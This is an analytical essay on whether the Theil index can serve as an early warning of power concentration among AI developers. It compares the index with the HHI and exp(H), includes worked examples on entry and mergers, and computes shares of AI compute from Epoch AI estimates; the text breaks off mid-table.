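# The Theil index of AI developers' shares as a measure of power concentration

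## The index and the danger it is meant to track

The Theil index is a measure of inequality that the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil introduced in 1967, borrowing its formula from information theory. Economists have mostly used it to describe how unevenly income is distributed across a population, but it works for any total divided among a group of holders. The holders could be AI developers, meaning organisations that train their own general-purpose AI models, and the total could be the computing power they control, the revenue they earn or the capability of what they build. Computing the index each quarter would give a single series to watch, and a lasting rise in it might be a warning that power over AI was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

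### Why people want a number

Power concentration here means that one actor or a few can impose decisions on others without effective checks. One reason to fear that AI could lead to this is that AI products depend on a chain of inputs, several of which have few suppliers. A product needs a model, the model needs computing power ("compute"), and compute needs chips. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, trace these dependencies across about 9,700 organisations. They argue that when a few actors hold the scarce inputs, those actors can set the terms of access, limit entry and shape competition across the industry.

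Economic power of this kind can also become political power. Drawing on the economist Luigi Zingales, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a firm that dominates its market has money to spend on political influence and a position worth protecting with it, so its economic and political power reinforce each other. Rulers and companies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A further worry, specific to AI, is that sufficiently capable systems could do the work instead.

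A common answer is to keep several developers competing. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) wants US policymakers to foster a "diversified, contestable, and competitive market" because competition makes incumbents keep innovating and encourages startups to introduce disruptive products. But such a policy needs a way to tell whether the market is becoming more concentrated. Nobody can observe power directly every quarter, but shares of compute or revenue are at least countable, and antitrust agencies have worked with indices of shares for decades.

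### Building the index

The panel is a list of n developers. A developer's share, s, is what it holds divided by what all n developers hold together, so the shares add up to 1.

The next ingredient is entropy. Kanbur (2024), in *Shannon-Theil-Rawls*, pictures it for incomes by drawing one dollar at random and asking whose it was. For compute, draw one chip at random from everything the panel holds and ask which developer has it. If one developer has nearly all the chips, hearing its name is no surprise, while hearing the name of a tiny holder is a large one. Information theory sets the size of the surprise at minus ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer with 80% of the chips gives a surprise of 0.22, and one with 20% gives 1.61. Entropy, H, is the average surprise over many draws:

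H = −Σ s ln s

When one developer holds everything, the answer is always the same and H is zero. (A developer with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum.) When all shares are equal, H reaches its maximum, which is ln n. The Theil index, T, is the gap between that maximum and the entropy of the actual shares:

T = ln n − H

T is therefore zero when all shares are equal and ln n when one member of the panel has the entire share. Dividing T by ln n gives the normalised Theil index, which runs from 0 to 1 for any panel of two or more members.

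In a panel of two developers with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.500. The maximum entropy for two developers is ln 2, or 0.693, so T is 0.193 and the normalised index is 0.278.

Comparing each share with the equal share, 1/n, gives the same figure. Conceição and Ferreira (2000) take this approach in *The Young Person's Guide to the Theil Index*. They divide each actual share by the equal share, take the logarithm, weight it by the actual share and add up the results. The larger developer has 1.6 times its equal share and contributes 0.376, and the smaller has 0.4 times and contributes −0.183, which again gives 0.193. Conceição and Ferreira first try simpler formulas, such as the plain difference between the actual and the equal share, which would also register inequality. The logarithm changes the response to further inequality. With plain differences,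 each percentage point that passes from the smaller holder to the larger adds the same amount. With T, a point adds about 0.004 when the leader has 60% and about 0.014 when it has 80%.

### What the number means

Theil interpreted the index as a quantity of information. In a 1967 passage that Conceição and Ferreira quote, he calls it "the expected information content of the indirect message" that turns population shares into income shares. When developers take the place of people, someone who knows only that the panel has n members would start by assigning each a share of 1/n. T measures how much information, on average, that person gains by learning the actual shares.

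*The Quantum Theil Index* (2017) gives an engineering interpretation of T as the extra bits needed to record each draw if one wrongly assumes equal shares. With two equally likely holders, recording who holds each chip takes one bit. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the theoretical minimum is 0.722 bits on average, so assuming equal shares wastes 0.278 bits per chip. This equals the normalised index because the maximum for two holders is one bit. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) also writes the two-holder index as an information distance from an even split.

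The economist Amartya Sen called the Theil index "an arbitrary formula" and said it was not "exactly overflowing with intuitive sense". His complaint has some force for a public warning system, since an official can explain to a legislature that one company has 80% of the chips but would struggle to explain an index of 0.193.

The name is also used for different quantities. Some industrial economists, working from firms' sales, have used "Theil's entropy measure" for plain entropy, H, which falls as concentration rises. Du Pisanie (2013), in *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm*, notes that economists sometimes call measures of this kind "inverse". The Open Risk Manual's *Theil Index*, an online reference page, defines the index as the sum of the shares times their logarithms, with neither the minus sign nor the ln n. Shares of 0.8 and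 0.2 can therefore give 0.193, 0.500 or −0.500, depending on the definition. If the leader's share rises to 90%, T rises to 0.368 while H falls to 0.325, so a reader who confused the two would mistake a rise in concentration for a fall.

### The antitrust index and the effective number of developers

Antitrust agencies use a different measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared shares, usually multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The panel of two above scores 6,800. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) points out that ecologists use the same formula and read it as a probability. If two chips are drawn at random, there is a 68% chance that the same developer holds both.

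The HHI was connected with the study of power before it was used in merger cases. Albert Hirschman first used a form of it in 1945, in a book on national power and foreign trade. Akimitsu credits that book with the idea that a large state can turn the trade dependence of smaller partners into political power.

Merger review needs a cut-off for the index, and the US agencies have changed theirs over time. The 1982 guidelines called for close scrutiny of mergers in markets with an HHI above 1,800. In 2010 the agencies raised the level for a "highly concentrated" market to 2,500, and in 2023 they lowered it to 1,800. These levels are easier to understand as an effective number, the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same index value. For the HHI, this is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, with shares as fractions, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms and 1,800 to about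 5.6. For entropy, it is exp(H). The table gives values calculated from the formulas for a panel of two.

| Leader's share | H | T | Normalised T | HHI | Effective number, exp(H) | Effective number, from HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 5,200 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.278 | 6,800 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.531 | 8,200 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
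| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The T column rises slowly at first, which is awkward for an early warning. Moving from equal shares to 60–40 covers 3% of the index's range, while moving from 90% to 100% covers nearly half. The HHI has the same pattern in a milder form.

The two effective numbers differ, sometimes substantially, because squaring gives large shares more weight. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, applied both to employment in US industries. The average industry's effective number of firms fell from 46.8 in 1990 to around 30 by 2015–2020 under the HHI, but rose from 649.9 in 1990 to 693.2 in 2020 under entropy. Concentration therefore rose by the first measure and fell slightly by the second. Adajar and colleagues found that the HHI and alternative measures moved closely together in the market for the cholesterol drug Lipitor after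 its patent ran out in 2012. A panel of AI developers, with perhaps a dozen members, is probably closer to the Lipitor market than to an industry with hundreds of firms.

### What AI studies publish

Studies of concentration in AI report the HHI, the Gini coefficient or plain shares. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the HHI for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a rise from about 2.2 effective providers to 4.8. It labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines but not those of 2023. Akimitsu uses traffic on a single routing platform to estimate an HHI of about 1,150 for frontier-model usage in July 2026. This estimate and the early 2026 figure come from different data a few months apart, and they differ by more than four times the change that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* records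 over the preceding year.

Akimitsu argues more broadly that the debate focuses on the wrong part of the industry. By his figures, developers are among the least concentrated parts, whereas the advanced packaging of AI chips scores 8,100 and the most advanced lithography machines come from one company. If he is right, an index of developers' shares could stay low while their suppliers held the real leverage.

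*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 under equality and approaches 1 when one holder in a large group has everything. It finds a value of about 0.89 for influence over the benchmarks that researchers use to test models, even though the most prolific producer of models made only about 17% of the models. Top shares are more common. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports that the top 5% of countries held 58% of supercomputing capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks "concentration of power" among developers of open models by their shares of downloads. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

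No one appears to have published a Theil series for AI developers. Repeated searches of preprint archives and the wider web up to early December 2026 turned up none. One likely reason is that the HHI has an official threshold and the Theil index does not.

### Four tests for an early-warning metric

An early-warning metric moves in a known direction before the harm, early enough to act on and with few false alarms. A measure can describe inequality well and still be useless for this. The economists Hexter and Snow proposed an entropy index, relative entropy, for antitrust policy. A comment on their proposal, *Asymmetry, Entropy, and Policy*, objected that users must clearly understand a policy index, and that theory and evidence must both link it to how the industry performs. It concluded that relative entropy fell short on both requirements. Relative entropy is H divided by ln n, which is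 1 minus the normalised Theil index, so the objection applies almost unchanged to the Theil index. For AI developers, the requirements amount to four tests.

The metric must rise when power concentrates and fall when it spreads. Ahern and colleagues recall Hirschman's point that a measure of concentration, as opposed to inequality, has to fall when a new firm enters. T does not always do this, since it is zero for two equal developers and also for a hundred. Du Pisanie tested the common measures on made-up markets where it was clear which was more concentrated. The HHI and plain entropy ranked them correctly, while the Gini coefficient and relative entropy sometimes did not.

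The index must also give a regulator or legislature enough time to act. AI markets can move fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months, a period that would contain six quarterly readings. If the data for each reading came two quarters late, a third of the warning time would be lost.

The index must produce few false alarms. A quarterly index yields forty readings in a decade, so if one in twenty wrongly signaled danger, there would be two false alarms, probably more than the number of real ones. Ordinary competition could easily cause false alarms. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, and a developer that releases a much better model would raise the index in this way.

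Finally, the index's inputs have to be obtainable. Competition authorities can demand figures from firms, but outsiders depend on company disclosures and estimates. Even the definitions are unclear. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it is debatable whether OpenAI's compute includes the chips on which a cloud partner runs OpenAI's models for other customers, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports ordinary business and how much supports frontier AI. Adajar and colleagues note that the HHI remains fairly informative when data on very small firms are missing, provided the largest shares are accurate. T is more sensitive to such gaps, because omitting any small developer changes n. In AI, however, much of the uncertainty concerns the largest developers, and errors in their figures distort both indices.

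## What entry, exit, mergers and grouping do to the index

Suppose five developers hold invented shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of some total, such as computing power. Their entropy is 1.544 and the maximum for five developers is ln 5, or 1.609, so T is 0.065. The HHI is 2,250, and the effective number of developers, exp(H), is 4.7. The table gives the values after changes to this panel that could happen in a real industry.

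| Situation | n | T | Normalised T | HHI | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting panel | 5 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 2,250 | 4.69 |
| Leader reaches 60% | 5 | 0.408 | 0.254 | 4,050 | 3.32 |
| Ten entrants take 0.5% each | 15 | 0.927 | 0.342 | 2,033 | 5.94 |
| Two smallest merge | 4 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 2,550 | 3.96 |
| Two smallest merge, vanished firm stays at zero | 5 | 0.233 | 0.145 | 2,550 | 3.96 |
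| One survivor | 1 | 0 | undefined | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| One survivor, four dead firms stay at zero | 5 | 1.609 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

The HHI and exp(H) move in the expected direction in every row. T does so as long as the list of developers stays the same, but it can move sharply in the wrong direction when the list changes.

### Changes among the same five developers

Suppose the leader doubles its share to 60% and the others fall to 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. T rises about sixfold, to 0.408, and the HHI rises to 4,050, so both indices register the kind of change an early warning is meant to detect.

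T is reliable here because it obeys the principle of transfers, which requires an index to rise whenever share passes from a smaller holder to a larger one. If a small amount ε passes from a developer with share b to one with a larger share a, T rises by about ε ln(a/b). The HHI also obeys this principle, but it rises by about 2ε(a − b), with shares as fractions.

When share moves from one developer to another, the change in T depends on the ratio between their shares, while the change in the HHI depends on the difference. Moving 0.1 percentage points from a developer with 10% to one with 30% adds 0.0011 to T, and so does moving it from a developer with 1% to one with 3%. The first transfer adds about 4 points to the HHI and the second about 0.4. T is therefore much more sensitive than the HHI to changes among very small developers, where the data are usually worst.

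### Newcomers

If ten startups enter the original panel with 0.5% each, the five incumbents give up 5% of the total in proportion to their size, and the leader falls from 30% to 28.5%. If anything, the industry has become slightly less concentrated. The HHI falls to 2,033 and exp(H) rises to 5.9, but T jumps to 0.927, more than twice its value when the leader had 60%.

The jump follows from the formula T = ln n − H. Going from five developers to fifteen raises ln n by 1.099, however little the newcomers hold. Because they hold so little, the entropy H rises by only 0.236, so T rises by the difference, 0.862.

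Adding just one developer with almost no share to a list of five raises T by ln(6/5), or 0.182. For a change in shares among the original five to raise T as much, the leader would have to grow from 30% to about 50%, with the other four shrinking in proportion. An analyst could therefore produce a rise that large by adding one obscure company to the list.

A larger entrant does better, though not by much. If a sixth developer arrives and takes its share proportionally from the others, T falls only when that share is between about 12% and 23%, and the lowest value it can reach is 0.054. The HHI falls for any entrant with less than about 37%. (Above that level the entrant is itself a new dominant firm, and a rise is reasonable.)

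Du Pisanie found the same fault in a market with shares of 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. When six firms entered with 1% each, the HHI fell from 2,650 to 2,370, as it should. Relative entropy fell from 0.889 to 0.697, so the normalised Theil index rose from 0.111 to 0.303. The Gini coefficient nearly doubled, from 0.320 to 0.625.

### Mergers and departures

If the two smallest developers in the original panel merge, the shares become 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. The HHI rises by 300 points, but T falls from 0.065 to 0.010 because the four remaining developers are closer in size than the original five were.

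Whether T rises or falls after a merger depends on the partners' shares. A merger always lowers entropy, which raises T, but it also reduces the number of developers, n, which lowers T. Going from five developers to four lowers ln n by 0.223. Merging the two smallest lowers entropy by 0.168, so T falls, while merging the two largest lowers entropy by 0.379, so T rises, to 0.221. If two equal partners in a panel of five merge, T stays the same when their combined share is about 32%. Below that share, T falls as if concentration had decreased. A large developer that bought small rivals one at a time could therefore lower the index for a while.

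The next table shows how the index changes as developers leave. At each step the smallest remaining developer drops out, and the others divide its share in proportion to their own.

| Developers left | T, survivors only | T, departed firms stay at zero | HHI | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 2,250 | 4.69 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.255 | 2,654 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.524 | 3,422 | 2.96 |
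| 2 | 0.004 | 0.920 | 5,041 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.609 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

In the second column, which counts only surviving firms, T falls at every step as the industry collapses into a monopoly. It ends at zero, the value for perfect equality, because a sole survivor has no other firm to be unequal to. Anyone watching this series for signs of danger would have been reassured throughout. If the departed firms stay on the list with shares of zero, T rises at every step and ends at its maximum, ln 5. Both columns cover the same industry and differ only in whether they include departed firms.

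### Why an inequality index behaves this way

These results follow from a property that economists deliberately build into measures of income inequality. Suppose every developer splits into two identical halves, so that the panel becomes ten developers with 15%, 15%, 12.5%, 12.5% and so on. Each share s has become two shares of s/2. The entropy of the new panel is

H′ = −Σ 2 × (s/2) ln(s/2) = H + ln 2

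and the maximum entropy is ln 2n, or ln n + ln 2. The extra ln 2 cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so T stays at 0.065. The same happens with three copies or a hundred. For incomes this makes sense, because it lets economists compare a small country with a large one. For an industry it is a serious drawback. Ten independent developers are harder to coordinate, buy or coerce than five, and a measure of concentration ought to show it. The HHI halves, to 1,125, and exp(H) doubles, to 9.4.

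In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) prove that the trouble with newcomers follows from this property together with two others. An index must rise when a member with nothing joins if it satisfies cloning (the property just described), the principle of transfers, and scale invariance, which means that multiplying everyone's holdings by the same number leaves the index unchanged. Hurley and Rickard were working on signal processing, where a "sparse" signal has most of its energy in a few components, but they took most of their criteria from the literature on income.

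A panel of two developers is enough to show the proof. Three copies of the panel have the same index as the original, because cloning doesn't change the index. Suppose each developer in the third copy then gives half its holdings to each of its two twins. The twins started out equal, so every transfer makes the distribution less equal and the index rises. The result is two copies of the original panel, scaled up by half, plus two developers with nothing. Scaling doesn't change the index, so this is equivalent to two copies of the original panel with one empty developer added to each, which by cloning has the same index as one such copy. Adding an empty developer to the original panel therefore raises its index.

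Hurley and Rickard consider this desirable and call it the "Babies" criterion, because newborns have no wealth and so make its distribution more unequal. T has all three properties, so any adjusted version that keeps them will still rise when a developer with zero share joins.

Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) quotes Hirschman's explanation of why he proposed a new index instead of using an existing inequality measure. He argued that concentration, in the sense of "control by the few", can arise either because many producers have very unequal shares or because there are few producers. An inequality index can detect only the first. In a 1964 note, he complained that several recent papers had called his index a "Gini index", confusing it with the kind of measure he was trying to avoid.

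The economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay later turned the distinction into a set of tests, which du Pisanie used. Besides satisfying the principle of transfers, a concentration measure must rise when firms merge and fall when a firm of below-average size enters and the incumbents shrink in proportion. T fails both the merger and entry tests.

Du Pisanie recounts a dispute over concentration in South African manufacturing in which the two sides had, in effect, measured different things. Fourie and Smit used the Gini coefficient and found that concentration tended to rise between 1972 and 1982. Leach reworked the figures for 1972 to 1985 with the Rosenbluth index, which, unlike the Gini, takes account of the number of firms, and found a downward trend.

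### The case for a power index that rises with newcomers

Ray and Singer make a serious argument on the other side in their 1973 article, *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*. They wanted an index of how unevenly military, industrial and demographic strength was spread among states, for a study of war among the major powers between 1816 and 1965. The number of major powers varied between five and eight, so their problem was close to that of a panel of AI developers, which also has few members and changes in size.

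Ray and Singer imagined a group of three nations, one of which has 90% of the group's military aircraft. Two more nations join, and the leader builds enough aircraft to keep its 90%. An antitrust economist would say that concentration had fallen, since five nations now share what three shared before. Ray and Singer thought one could reasonably say that the concentration of power had risen, because a third of the members held 90% of the aircraft at first and only a fifth did afterwards.

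Ray and Singer also give an example much like the ten startups. Five states have 20% each, and ten more join with 0.1% each. The HHI drops slightly, from 0.200 to 0.196 on a scale of 0 to 1. They found this response questionable for a measure of power, because the group now has ten almost powerless members and five far more powerful ones. T rises sharply, from 0 to 1.04, as their objection suggests a measure of power should.

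The index they settled on, CON, is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of members. With shares as fractions, this works out as

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The sum of squared shares is the HHI, and its lowest possible value with n members is 1/n. CON is therefore the square root of the fraction of the distance the HHI has moved from its minimum to its maximum. It is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one member has everything. In the aircraft example, CON rises from 0.85 to 0.875 if the smaller nations have equal shares.

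CON does not follow the cloning rule. In one of Ray and Singer's examples, the number of states doubles and each state's share halves. The Gini coefficient stays the same, the HHI halves and CON falls from 0.26 to 0.17, which they thought was the most sensible of the three responses. When one member has everything, CON is 1 whether there are five members or twelve. Ray and Singer accepted this limitation because no state in their data ever came close to having everything. Such cases matter most for an index meant to warn of a monopoly in AI, although CON would at least be at its maximum in them.

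For the five developers, CON starts at 0.18. It rises to 0.51 when the leader reaches 60% and to 0.38 when the ten startups arrive. CON therefore rises with new entrants, as T does, but it is higher when the leader dominates than when the startups arrive, whereas the reverse is true of T and even of the normalised Theil index.

Taagepera and Ray (1977) showed in *A Generalized Index of Concentration* that the two indices are closely related. They replaced the square in CON with an arbitrary power and adjusted the rest of the formula so that the index still ran from 0 to 1. A power of 2 gives CON. As the power approaches 1, the formula becomes the normalised Theil index, which communication engineers call "relative redundancy". The higher the power, the more the result depends on the largest member.

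Whether Ray and Singer's reasoning carries over to AI developers depends on what the small members of the panel represent. In their setting, a weak state is a potential victim of strong ones, so adding weak states means that the strong dominate more of the world. A small AI developer is mainly an alternative supplier that customers, governments and staff can turn to if the leaders abuse their position, and its arrival weakens the leaders a little. Most of the people over whom a dominant developer might have power are not developers, so they are missing from the panel however many startups it includes.

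Ray and Singer objected that the HHI could give a perfectly equal system a higher score than an unequal system with more members. Their index, CON, avoids this by giving every perfectly equal system a score of zero, as T does. Two developers that each held half of the world's AI capacity would therefore score zero on both indices. If power concentration includes control by a few, an index of it should not give such a pair the lowest possible score.

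Their argument is stronger when the holders are countries. The panel could then include every state, most of which have almost no AI compute and might actually be dominated. Its membership would hardly change from one quarter to the next, so T would have a stable n.

### Splitting the index between blocs

T has looked like a poor choice so far, but much of its popularity among economists comes from one advantage, which is that it divides exactly into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. For AI developers, the groups might be countries, alliances, or companies with open and closed models.

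The split follows from writing T as Σ s ln(ns), which is the same formula rearranged. Suppose a bloc has m of the n developers and a combined share S, and one of its members has a fraction w of what the bloc holds. That member's share of the whole is s = Sw, and its logarithm separates into two:

ln(ns) = ln[S ÷ (m/n)] + ln(mw)

The first logarithm compares the bloc's share with its share of the membership. The second compares the developer with an equal share of its own bloc. Averaging over all developers gives

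T = Σ S ln[S ÷ (m/n)] + Σ S × T(bloc)

where both sums run over blocs and T(bloc) is the Theil index of a bloc taken alone.

Suppose one bloc has two developers with 50% and 30% of the world total, and another has two with 10% each. The blocs then hold 80% and 20%, and each has half the developers. The between-bloc part of the index is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or 0.193, the same as for a panel of two developers with 80% and 20%. Within the first bloc, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, which give a Theil index of 0.032. Weighted by the bloc's 80% share, this adds 0.025. The second bloc adds nothing because its developers have equal shares. The sum is 0.218, exactly the index for the four developers together, and the between-bloc part makes up nearly nine-tenths of it.

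Splitting T into parts within and between blocs could be very useful to someone reading the index every quarter. If the leader takes 10 percentage points from the other developer in its bloc, T rises to 0.297, and all of the increase is within blocs. If instead the first bloc takes 10 points from the second, and the split inside each bloc stays the same, T rises to 0.396, and almost all of the increase is between blocs. The first change is a matter for a national competition authority and the second for foreign ministries, but a reader could not tell which had happened from a single figure for the whole panel.

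Ahern and colleagues applied a related split to US employment between 1990 and 2020. They found that employment within the average county had spread across a larger effective number of firms, while counties had become more alike. A national total alone could not have shown these two changes.

The split also depends on how many developers each bloc is said to have, because the part between blocs compares each bloc's share of the total with its share of the number of developers. Adding ten developers with practically nothing to the second bloc raises this part from 0.193 to 1.087, even though both blocs hold what they held before. A government that funded a dozen tiny laboratories would therefore appear to have fallen far behind.

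Entropy can also be split without this problem. In *Measuring Biodiversity and Spatial Structuring of Economic Activity Through Entropy*, Marcon applies ecologists' methods for splitting it to economics. The entropy of the panel is the entropy of the blocs' shares plus the average entropy inside the blocs, weighted by their shares. For the four developers, this is 0.500 + 0.668 = 1.168. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product of effective numbers, in which 1.65 effective blocs times 1.95 effective developers in a typical bloc gives 3.22 effective developers overall. These figures are easier to explain than 0.193 and 0.025, and they do not depend on the number of developers listed, so adding ten laboratories with almost no share would barely change them.

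The method also works when the same developers appear in several groups, such as the markets for coding tools, chatbots and image generators. Ahern and colleagues give an example in which six firms of equal total size sell in three overlapping markets. The result is two effective markets with three effective firms in each.

The HHI is unreliable for splitting concentration into within-group and between-group parts. When groups differ in size, the average group can come out more diverse than the whole, which is absurd. Ahern and colleagues cite a proof by the ecologist Lou Jost that, in the family of measures that includes exp(H) and the HHI, only exp(H) and the plain count of firms never give this result. So the best argument for T over the HHI is an equally good argument for exp(H).

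### What the repairs cost

Dividing T by ln n makes the index easier to read, but the index still moves in the wrong direction. The entry of the ten startups raises it from 0.040 to 0.342, and the merger of the two smallest developers lowers it to 0.007.

Taagepera and Ray suggest picturing such values by finding the two-member system with the same score. The original panel is equivalent to a split of 62% to 38%. The equivalent is 79% to 21% with the leader at 60%, and 83% to 17% with the ten startups. This last split poorly describes how the arrival of ten tiny firms changes the actual shares.

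Normalising also means the index no longer splits exactly by bloc, because each bloc's own index would have to be divided by a different logarithm. Taagepera and Ray report that Theil himself preferred the unnormalised index for this reason. They add that it has some logic of its own, because it gives 13.8 when one person among a million has all the power and 2.3 when one person among ten does, and the first situation is arguably more concentrated.

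Keeping the list of developers fixed holds ln n constant, so T changes only when entropy does. Firms that are absorbed in a merger or shut down stay on the list with a share of zero. This corrects the results for mergers and departures but leaves no room for newcomers, which in AI can become important within a few quarters. Reserving empty places in advance can make room for them. With fifty places, T is 2.368 for the original panel, 2.711 with the leader at 60%, 2.536 after the merger and 2.131 after the ten startups arrive. It rises in the first two cases and falls in the third, as a measure of concentration should.

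The level of the index then no longer means much, because it depends mostly on the arbitrary choice of fifty. Its changes equal the changes in entropy with the sign reversed, so publishing entropy would be just as informative.

The index also depends on who counts as a member. Taagepera and Ray ask whether Austria between 1939 and 1944 was a state with no power or not a state at all, and whether a count of carmakers should include workshops that build five specialty cars a year. In their example, a system whose members have shares of 45%, 35%, 20%, 0% and 0% has a normalised Theil index of 0.348. Leaving out the two members with 0% lowers it to 0.045. Anyone computing the index for AI developers would have to decide whether to count a laboratory that has stopped training its own models and now adapts someone else's.

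**Using exp(H).** The effective number of developers is linked to T by a simple identity:

exp(H) = n × exp(−T)

The effective number, exp(H) = n × exp(−T), is 5 × exp(−0.065) = 4.7 for the original panel and 15 × exp(−0.927) = 5.9 with the ten startups. The rise is modest because the large increases in T and n mostly cancel. Readers can calculate exp(H) themselves whenever T and n are published together.

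Exp(H) passes the tests that T fails. It falls with every merger, rises when small firms enter and doubles when every firm splits in two. Because it falls as concentration rises, a warning threshold would have to be a minimum, but that is only a matter of presentation. A more serious drawback is how much weight it gives to small firms.

Ahern and colleagues show how much this weight can matter. They use a family of effective numbers with an adjustable setting, q:

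D = (Σ s^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 the effective number of firms is a plain count, and shares are irrelevant. At q = 2 it is the effective number from the HHI, in which large firms dominate. As q approaches 1 it becomes exp(H), which Ahern and colleagues describe as giving equal weight to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares. They found that concentration in US industries rose by the HHI but fell slightly by entropy, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of q. Between 1990 and 2020 the number of firms in the average industry rose from 941 to 1,106, while the largest firms pulled further ahead. At q = 2 the lead of the largest firms outweighs the growth in the number of firms, while at q = 1 the growth slightly outweighs the lead. Ahern and colleagues call their empirical results illustrative. The data cover only firms with at least twenty employees and come from a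 commercial database known to be unreliable for very small firms.

They prefer q = 1 mainly on statistical grounds. Firm sizes usually follow a distribution with a few giants and a very long tail, and the HHI can be badly biased in samples from such a distribution. In samples of 25 firms from one of these distributions, the effective number calculated from the HHI was 39.6% too high on average, compared with 3.7% for exp(H). This bias matters less for AI, because the panel is supposed to include all the important developers rather than a sample.

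A growing fringe of small developers can hide a growing leader, so the index can fail as an early warning. In the five-developer example, suppose the ten startups enter with 0.5% each and the leader also grows at the expense of the other four incumbents. The leader's share can rise from 30% to almost 52% before exp(H) falls back to its starting value of 4.7. Someone who watched only exp(H) would conclude that nothing had happened, although one developer now had more than half of the total. The HHI would have risen from 2,250 to about 3,200.

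Ahern and colleagues recommend plotting the effective number for a range of values of q, because any single value leaves something out. In this example, two values would have been enough to reveal the leader. The effective number from entropy is 4.7 at both the start and the end, while the one from the HHI falls from 4.4 to 3.1.

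## Measured shares of AI compute

Compute is the most promising quantity to index because Epoch AI has estimated, in a single unit, how much each of the largest developers uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). The unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which compares a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

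In these estimates, a developer "uses" all the chips it has available for research, training and running models for customers, whether it owns or rents them and even if some are idle. Epoch AI does not calculate a concentration index, so the last three columns below are calculated from its median estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Share, s | −s ln s | s² × 10,000 |
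|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.358 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.350 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.318 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.295 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.231 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 1.552 | 2,219 |

The fourth column adds up to the entropy, which is 1.5516 before rounding. Subtracting the entropy from ln 5 (1.6094) gives a T of 0.058, and dividing T by ln 5 gives a normalised index of 0.036. The last column adds up to the HHI. The effective number of developers is 4.7 by entropy and 4.5 by the HHI.

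### Nearly equal and highly concentrated

T is less than 4% of its maximum, so by this measure the five developers are close to equal, even though OpenAI has 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Their HHI, however, is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

Both readings are correct, because the HHI also depends on the number of developers, which an inequality index such as T ignores. The HHI splits exactly into two parts:

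Σs² = 1/n + Σ(s − 1/n)²

For these five, the HHI of 2,219 is 2,000 for their small number plus 219 for their unequal shares. T registers only the inequality.

Five developers always score at least 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so they count as highly concentrated under the 2023 threshold of 1,800, whatever their shares of compute. Under the 2010 threshold of 2,500, the result depends on their shares. A leader with four equal rivals, for example, would need 40% of the total for the group to reach that threshold.

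The thresholds are also meant for markets in which every seller is counted. These five developers do not compete to sell compute, and together they use less than half of the world's supply. The choice of five is provisional too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that frontier developers should in principle include labs with fewer chips but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI started with the largest American developers because its researchers know that part of the industry better.

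The HHI is more relevant than T to concerns about control by a few, though T shows, more reassuringly, that none of the five was far ahead of the rest.

### Change since 2023

Epoch AI's documentation also contains medians for the end of 2024, which allow a comparison over one year with the same five developers.

| Developer | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2025 | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
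| OpenAI | 26.2% | 28.4% | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 28.7% | 25.8% | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 19.4% | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.9% | 16.3% | 4.0× |
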